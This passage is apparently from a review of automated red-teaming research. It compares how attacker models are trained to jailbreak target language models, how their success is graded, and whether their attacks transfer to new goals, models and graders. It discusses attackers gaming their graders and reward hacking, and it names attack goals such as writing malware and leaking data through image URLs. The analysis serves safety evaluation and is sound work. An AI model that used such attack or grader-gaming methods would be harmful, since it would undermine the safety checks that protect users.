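| GFlowNet | 6.6 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 28.1 |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Active Attacks succeeded less often than the plain GFlowNet against the original targets. An evaluation that reported only this result would have ranked the plain GFlowNet first, even though it was the less useful attacker. Active Attacks did better only after the targets were fine-tuned. Its attacks succeeded 28.1% of the time against targets fine-tuned on the plain GFlowNet's attacks, while the plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against targets fine-tuned on those from Active Attacks.

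The abstract reports an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400 times. These figures are for the smallest target, and they describe attacks in opposite directions, not one attacker before and after a change. The 31.28% figure also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of about 26 points over three runs. The difference between the methods is large, but the factor of 400 comes mainly from dividing by a number close to zero.

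### Different wording or different weaknesses

Most studies measure the variety of attacks by the average distance between their embeddings, but Yun and colleagues found that this can be misleading. They give six attacks from the plain GFlowNet that all ask how to find out where somebody lives, but in wording different enough to keep the embeddings apart.

They propose using Llama Guard's categories of harm instead. Two attacks have a distance of 1 if they fall in different categories and 0 if they share one. The average over all pairs is then roughly

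variety = 1 − Σ (share of attacks in each category)²

Attacks spread evenly over six categories score 0.83, while a set with 90% of its attacks in one category and 1% in each of ten others scores 0.19. In the printed examples, Active Attacks covers six of the 11 categories, while each of the other reinforcement-learning methods covers only one.

However, a category describes the subject of an attack, not the weakness it exploits. One trick applied to six subjects would score 0.83 even if a single fix would stop it everywhere, while six unrelated tricks for obtaining the same information would score 0.

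Retraining the target tests variety more directly. If fine-tuning on one set of attacks also stops a second set, the two probably exploit the same weakness, however different they look. By this measure, the novelty terms added limited variety, since 39.2% of the plain GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded against targets fine-tuned on the attacks found with those terms.

The ablation by Liu, Zhou and colleagues also shows how much the two kinds of measure can conflict. With the weakened copy, the strategies' embeddings were more similar, but the success rate after the defence rose from 14.4% to 35.6%. Variety can't explain the whole increase, because 35.6% is higher than the 26.0% success rate before the defence. Either the defence did little or the second attack was stronger for some other reason.

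Fine-tuning can also stop attacks by making the target refuse too much. Yun and colleagues tested their targets on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and found little change, but none of the benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Llama Guard 2 supplied the reward, the verdicts and the categories, and one of the attacks it counted as successful is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus. Fine-tuning a target to refuse that question would raise its measured defence rate but make it less useful.

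## Do the attacks work on new goals, new models and other graders?

An attacker that earns a high reward in training has succeeded on particular goals, against one target, as judged by one grader. To be useful on another system, its attacks may also have to work for new goals, against new targets, and according to graders that weren't used in its reward. An attacker can succeed at any one of these and fail at the other two.

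The success rate under the training grader doesn't measure whether attacks work on new goals, new models or other graders. Suppose an attacker is trained to make a target model write insults, and the grader marks 85% of its attempts as successful. The attacker may have learned a good general method, or it may have learned wording that works only on this target, a trick that produces only insults, or a way to get responses that the grader mistakes for insults. The reward is the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the target, the goals or the grader and keep the rest fixed.

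Published tests often change two or three of these at once. This makes the tests harder, but if the success rate falls, nobody can tell which change caused it.

### One goal and one detector

Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, wanted an attacker that could work from a plain description of any goal, including goals it hadn't been trained on. But they first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model with ordinary safety training, on one goal at a time, using a garak detector for the reward. The three goals were to make the target print raw terminal control codes, put personal data into the web address of an image, and write malware.

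Training usually raised the success rate above that of untrained Qwen3. Five passes through the training data worked better than three for the control codes and the image addresses, while success on malware was highest after three. The attacks stayed simple, and some earned their reward through shortcuts. Besides making the vague requests for a script, the attacker sometimes copied an example attack from its own instructions. Many of the image addresses contained a placeholder instead of personal data, because the target had no user data to leak.

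The researchers tried two reward scales. The first gave 0 for an unreadable attack, 0.2 for a failed one and 1 for a success, and the second gave −0.2, 0 and 1. They found no substantial difference, as the arithmetic of GRPO would suggest. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, and adding 0.2 to the second scale gives 0, 0.2 and 1.2, which is nearly the first scale.

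### Fifteen goals and generated rubrics

In the main method, a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, reads a short description of each goal and writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions about the response. Each training instruction combines the goal with one example and one disguise. The best attackers trained on the −0.2, 0 and 1 scale.

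The paper lists 15 training goals, most of them kinds of abusive language such as insults, slurs and threats. The six held-out goals are very different, all of them technical: the control codes, malware, code that exploits a template engine, and invented software packages in Python, Ruby and Rust. The garak detectors, which were not used in this training, graded the held-out attacks.

| Attacker | Training goals, graded by rubric | Held-out goals, graded by detector |
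|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 8B | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Best in validation, trained against Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best of those trained against Qwen3 8B | not given | 37.8% |

Training added 51 percentage points on the familiar goals and 8.5 on the held-out ones, so about a sixth of the gain carried over. For the attacker in the last row, the held-out gain was 17 points.

The two columns differ in grader as well as goals. All the training goals also come from garak, so its detectors could have graded attacks on them, and those scores would help explain the drop. If the best attacker scored 80% on its training goals with the detectors, most of the fall to 29.35% would come from the unfamiliar goals. If it scored 35%, most of the fall would come from the change of grader. The 85% is also close to a training score, because Qwen3 235B graded those attacks with the same kind of generated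 rubric that had supplied the reward.

The validation set consisted of training goals, so it favoured whichever attacker had learned those best. That attacker did 8 points worse on held-out goals than the one in the last row. Similarly, three passes of training gave the highest success on the training goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, and Padmakumar and colleagues suspect overfitting after the first pass. A validation set with separate goals could have revealed this. Quoting 37.8% as the main result would be generous, because that attacker could be picked out only by its results on the held-out test itself.

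Either Qwen3 8B or the target model itself applied the rubric during training, and the target was usually the better judge. This is surprising, because a model may have the same blind spots when judging its outputs as when writing them, but size could explain it. When Qwen3 8B was the target, the two options were the same, and the other two targets, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B, are both larger than Qwen3 8B.

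Training made successful attacks slightly less varied on average, so the researchers added a reward for differing from a stored set of the untrained model's attacks. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on the training goals, raised it on the held-out goals and made attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had worked best without the added reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The paper gives the reward for a successful attack as 0.2 in both of these runs but 1.0 everywhere else. The 0.2 may be a misprint, but if it isn't, novelty counted for five times as much relative to success as it would have with a reward of 1.0, which might be enough to explain the collapse.

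Both trained and untrained attackers scored zero on some held-out goals because the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checks. For example, the instructions for stealing data through image URLs did not make clear that the target had to produce an image, which is the only output the detector accepts. Such goals lower both averages. If a third of the goals were impossible for this reason, the rates on the rest would be 44.0% and 31.3%, compared with 29.35% and 20.87% across all goals.

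That goal is missing from the list of six, so the list is probably incomplete. The size of the test set also suggests this. The researchers asked for 100 examples and 20 disguises per goal, which would give 12,000 instructions for six goals, but the set has 29,400. Even a set this large is weak evidence about new goals in general if it covers only a handful of them. Two of the six, control codes and malware, had also featured in the first experiments, so the people who designed the attacker's training already knew about them, although they were new to the attacker. Every result comes from a single run.

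### What changed besides the reward

Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking with the main method. They suggest that the detailed instructions and varied rubrics limited it. This may be right, but the number of goals, the instructions and the reward all changed between the two sets of experiments, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

For example, the two shortcuts from the first experiments would have disappeared even if a detector had still supplied the reward. One was copying an example attack from the instructions, and the new instructions didn't contain one. The other was asking vaguely for a script, which earned a reward when malware was the training goal. The main experiment held malware out of training, so the attacker never received a reward for that goal.

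Having many goals may also have helped, whichever kind of grader scored the responses, because a request for a script is useless when the next goal is an insult. But Beutel and colleagues used 5,000 goals, and their jailbreak attackers still learned mainly to trigger the one classifier that scored them all.

### Judging by written policy

Most tests of new goals use a list of harmful requests that the attacker hasn't seen. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, argues that no list covers every risk, and that a target fine-tuned to refuse the listed requests may just have memorised them. It instead defines success by Llama Guard's written policy, which has 14 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and elections, each with a definition. The attacker receives a category and its definition, makes up its own request, and succeeds if the target's response violates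 the policy for that category.

The attacker, Gemma 3 27B, writes thousands of attacks per category. The target answers each one five times, and the attack counts as a success only if Llama Guard 3 labels all five responses unsafe. A category is "covered" if more than 10% of the attacks on it succeed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained attacker covered nine of the 14 categories, with an average success rate of 21.1%.

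Hu and colleagues then trained the attacker on those nine categories and tested it on the other five. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of attacks and makes the better one more likely. The better attack in each pair had succeeded in all five attempts, and the worse one in at most three. Success rates rose two- to fourfold on both the familiar and new categories. With 2,000 pairs per category, the attacker covered 13 of the 14 categories, with an average success rate of 56.2%. Above 3,000 pairs, success on the new categories began to fall, much as it did with longer training at NVIDIA.

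The five held-out categories were the ones where the untrained attacker had done worst, so this was not an easy split. But Llama Guard 3 was the grader throughout. If it makes the same error in every category, an attacker that learns to exploit that error on nine categories will appear to generalise to the other five.

Judging by policy also lets the attacker choose the easiest request in each category. One category covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a detailed answer to a fairly ordinary medical question might count. A success rate of 56% therefore doesn't mean the target would help with 56% of the harmful requests people actually make. Hu and colleagues count the distinct topics among successful attacks to discourage attackers from repeating one easy subject. Removing near-duplicates from the training pairs raised that count from 182 to 346 and lowered the average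 success rate only from 56.2% to 52.5%.

### Other targets

Attacks often work on models other than the one used to find them. Atoxia's attacks on Llama 2 sometimes worked on closed models, and later studies report much higher rates. Hu and colleagues took successful attacks on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. In most pairings, between 81% and 89% still worked. The exceptions were attacks found on two Mistral models and Qwen2.5 and then tried on Llama 3 8B, where only about 62% worked.

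False successes can also transfer. Suppose a target refuses an attack but repeats the harmful request in its refusal, and the grader misclassifies the refusal as compliance. Other targets will probably refuse in similar words, and the same grader will misclassify those refusals too. The attack will then have a high transfer rate even though no target complied. Llama Guard was the judge in the policy tests, so the rates above may include some of these false successes. Tests on new targets are far more convincing if they also use a new grader.

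Transfer also depends on the target's defences. In a separate test on HarmBench's 200 behaviours, Hu and colleagues had the untrained attacker write 1,000 attacks per behaviour, kept the 30 that did best against two small Llama models, and sent those to other models from 2024 and 2025. A behaviour counted as broken if any of the 30 attacks worked. The attacks broke 99.5% of behaviours on GPT-4o, 87.5% on GPT-oss 120B, 56.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 14% to 23% on GPT-5 with little reasoning. With more reasoning, GPT-5 returned errors instead of responses to most of the attacks, and the rate was zero.

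An attacker trained with a learned classifier as its reward can transfer widely. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B attacker in conversations of up to five turns with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small target. The reward was 1 if a safety classifier scored any response above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A second classifier discarded conversations that went off topic, which partly serves the same purpose as a relevance multiplier in a rubric. On 200 HarmBench goals not used in training, the attacker's success rate averaged 81.5% across 12 other targets, ranging from 53.5% on GPT-oss 20B to 90% on GPT-4.1 mini.

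These goals were new but similar to the training goals, since both sets were requests for harmful content. The result also doesn't isolate the classifier's effect, because the attacker had first learned from 397 attack conversations and, in training, tried several alternative messages at each turn.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that training against a relatively strong target, GPT-4.1, produced more effective and transferable attacks. Guo and colleagues' results show that a strong target isn't always necessary. The attacker's ability to respond to the target may matter more than the target's strength. On HarmBench, Bullwinkel and colleagues' single-message attacker did 11 to 18.5 points worse on three unseen models than on GPT-4.1, while the version that could read each response and continue did only 2.5 to 9 points worse.

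### One set of attacks, several graders

Re-scoring finished attacks with another grader takes little compute, because the responses already exist. *REPRO* (2026), which improves attacks by evolutionary search, did this because the methods it was compared with had each used a different judge. Its own judge, Qwen3 8B, showed substantial agreement with GPT-4 and Mistral Small 24B. Using either of those models instead would have raised the reported success rate, so a lenient judge does not explain the result. But all three are general language models following written instructions, and they may make the same mistakes.

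*Red-TTT* (2026) is a better test of training because it updates the attacker's weights during the attack. The attacker makes 120 attempts in 15 rounds of eight, with an update between rounds, and the control is the same attacker making 120 attempts without updates. An independent judge, Gemini 3 Flash, re-scored the responses under two rubrics, the stricter of which required a response to be unsafe, relevant and useful. The stricter rubric lowered success rates for both trained and untrained attackers, but the trained attacker still succeeded more often.

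Attacks can also score much lower when the grading changes. When Beutel and colleagues re-scored their attacks by goal, most of the success disappeared. When Lee, Kim and colleagues replaced a hate-speech classifier with Llama Guard, attacks that had scored 0.9 scored almost nothing. *Red-TTT* compared a trained attacker with an untrained one under every grader. This is the comparison that matters, because a harsh grader lowers both attackers' scores.

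A comparison between papers can mix results from different graders even when no one has re-scored anything. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, the rival method that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared with theirs. Both papers report success rates against Qwen2.5 7B before any extra training.

| Benchmark | Paulus and colleagues, graded by GPT-4o | Bullwinkel and colleagues, graded by each benchmark's recommended classifier |
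|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 18.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 85.9% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 23.7% |

Some of the gap on HarmBench and WildGuardTest may arise because the two papers selected different prompts. But on WildJailbreak both papers used the disguised harmful requests, and the figures still differ by 16 points. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's results from the earlier paper, so the 8.5% for AdvGame and the 21.2% for their own method come from different graders. If GPT-4o graded their target more leniently by the same proportion, 21.2% would become about 17%. AdvGame would probably still be ahead, but the margin is uncertain.

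Re-scoring recorded attacks with a new grader cannot show what would happen if that grader supplied the reward during training, because the attacks came from training on the old reward. Training on a different reward would have produced different attacks that fooled the new grader in different ways.

### Whether the reward makes the target safer

Developers often want attacks they can use to train the target. The reward should then be judged by how well the trained target resists attacks, including those from other sources. Paulus and colleagues come closest to testing this while changing only the reward.

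Paulus and colleagues train an attacker and a target together. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways, the target responds to both, and a judge picks the response that better serves the attacker's goal. That goal is compliance for harmful requests and refusal for harmless ones. A rewrite that abandons the original request always loses to one that keeps to it. They don't simply reverse the target's reward, because that would also reward the attacker for making the target write gibberish.

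In one variation, the judge scored each response separately, and the program selected the response with the higher score. In another, the attacker learned only to write in the required format. The table shows attack success rates against the resulting Qwen2.5 7B target, with GPT-4o as the final grader.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
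| Judge compares two responses | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Judge compares, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |

Scoring responses separately left the target about two to four times as easy to attack as comparing them did. The validation rewards during training suggested the opposite, because each run's reward came from its own judge. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, though they don't claim that comparing responses is always better.

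But the judge also supplied the target's reward, so better attacks may not be why the target became safer. The last row suggests that they played a modest part. With an attacker that had never learned to succeed, the rate on WildJailbreak still fell by 53 points, and training the attacker lowered it by another 8. On HarmBench, training the attacker made almost no difference. When the researchers used the full method on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that the target answered dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%, so part of that model's safety came from refusing too much.

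Safety training also works less well against attacks unlike those used in it. Training on attacks from Bullwinkel and colleagues' strongest attacker reduced the attack success rate from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN's collection of human jailbreaks. They think this may be because their attacker uses a narrow range of approaches.

An attacker can keep most of its success rate against a target trained to refuse its attacks if the attacker is retrained too. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama target to refuse the attacks found so far, retrained the attacker against it, and then repeated both steps once. The retrained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% after the first round and 39.4% after the second. For an attacker with no training, it fell from 21.1% to 13.7% over the two rounds. Safety training therefore cut the untrained attacker's success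 rate by about a third and the retrained attacker's by less than a fifth.

### A controlled comparison of rewards

None of these experiments compares a fixed reward, a learned safety classifier and a rubric under equal conditions. NVIDIA's materials could support most of that comparison, because its training goals already have both detectors and rubrics, and a safety classifier covers most of the goals. The obvious exceptions are the antivirus strings and product keys, whose results would need to be reported separately.

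The experiment would train the same Qwen3 8B attacker three times, once with each reward. Several things have to stay equal.

- The attacker starts from the same weights and receives the same instructions, which reveal nothing about the grader.
- The target is the same frozen model, and each attacker gets the same number of responses from it and the same number of updates.
- All three rewards are pass/fail, since a graded reward changes how fast the attacker learns even if its verdicts are no better.
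- The researchers fix the length of training in advance, or choose it on goals that appear in neither training nor the final test.

An untrained attacker with the same number of attempts would serve as the control, as in *Red-TTT*. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the number of goals, each reward would need one version with a single goal and another with all of them, making six versions in total. Each version should be run five times, because Bullwinkel and colleagues saw spreads of up to 17 points between identical runs. One pass through NVIDIA's data took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, so 30 runs of that length would take about 7,200 GPU-hours.

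The tests would then change one thing at a time: new goals with the old target, and old goals with new targets. All three graders would score every attacker's results, which gives a table of nine success rates for each test. An attacker that does well only under its own grader has probably learned that grader's mistakes. People would have to settle the true rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each attacker needs roughly

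n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled responses. For rates of 30% and 38%, about the gap between NVIDIA's two trained attackers on held-out goals, n is about 550. It would be higher in practice, because responses to attacks on the same goal tend to resemble one another.

A last stage would fine-tune a fresh copy of the target on each attacker's attacks, using the same number of attacks for every copy and identical refusals as the desired responses. It would then test every copy against all the attackers and a collection of human jailbreaks. Unlike in AdvGame, the reward could then affect the target only through the attacks. If detectors and rubrics gave similar results with 15 goals, and both led to shortcuts with one goal, the number of goals would explain NVIDIA's improvement better than the rubrics would.
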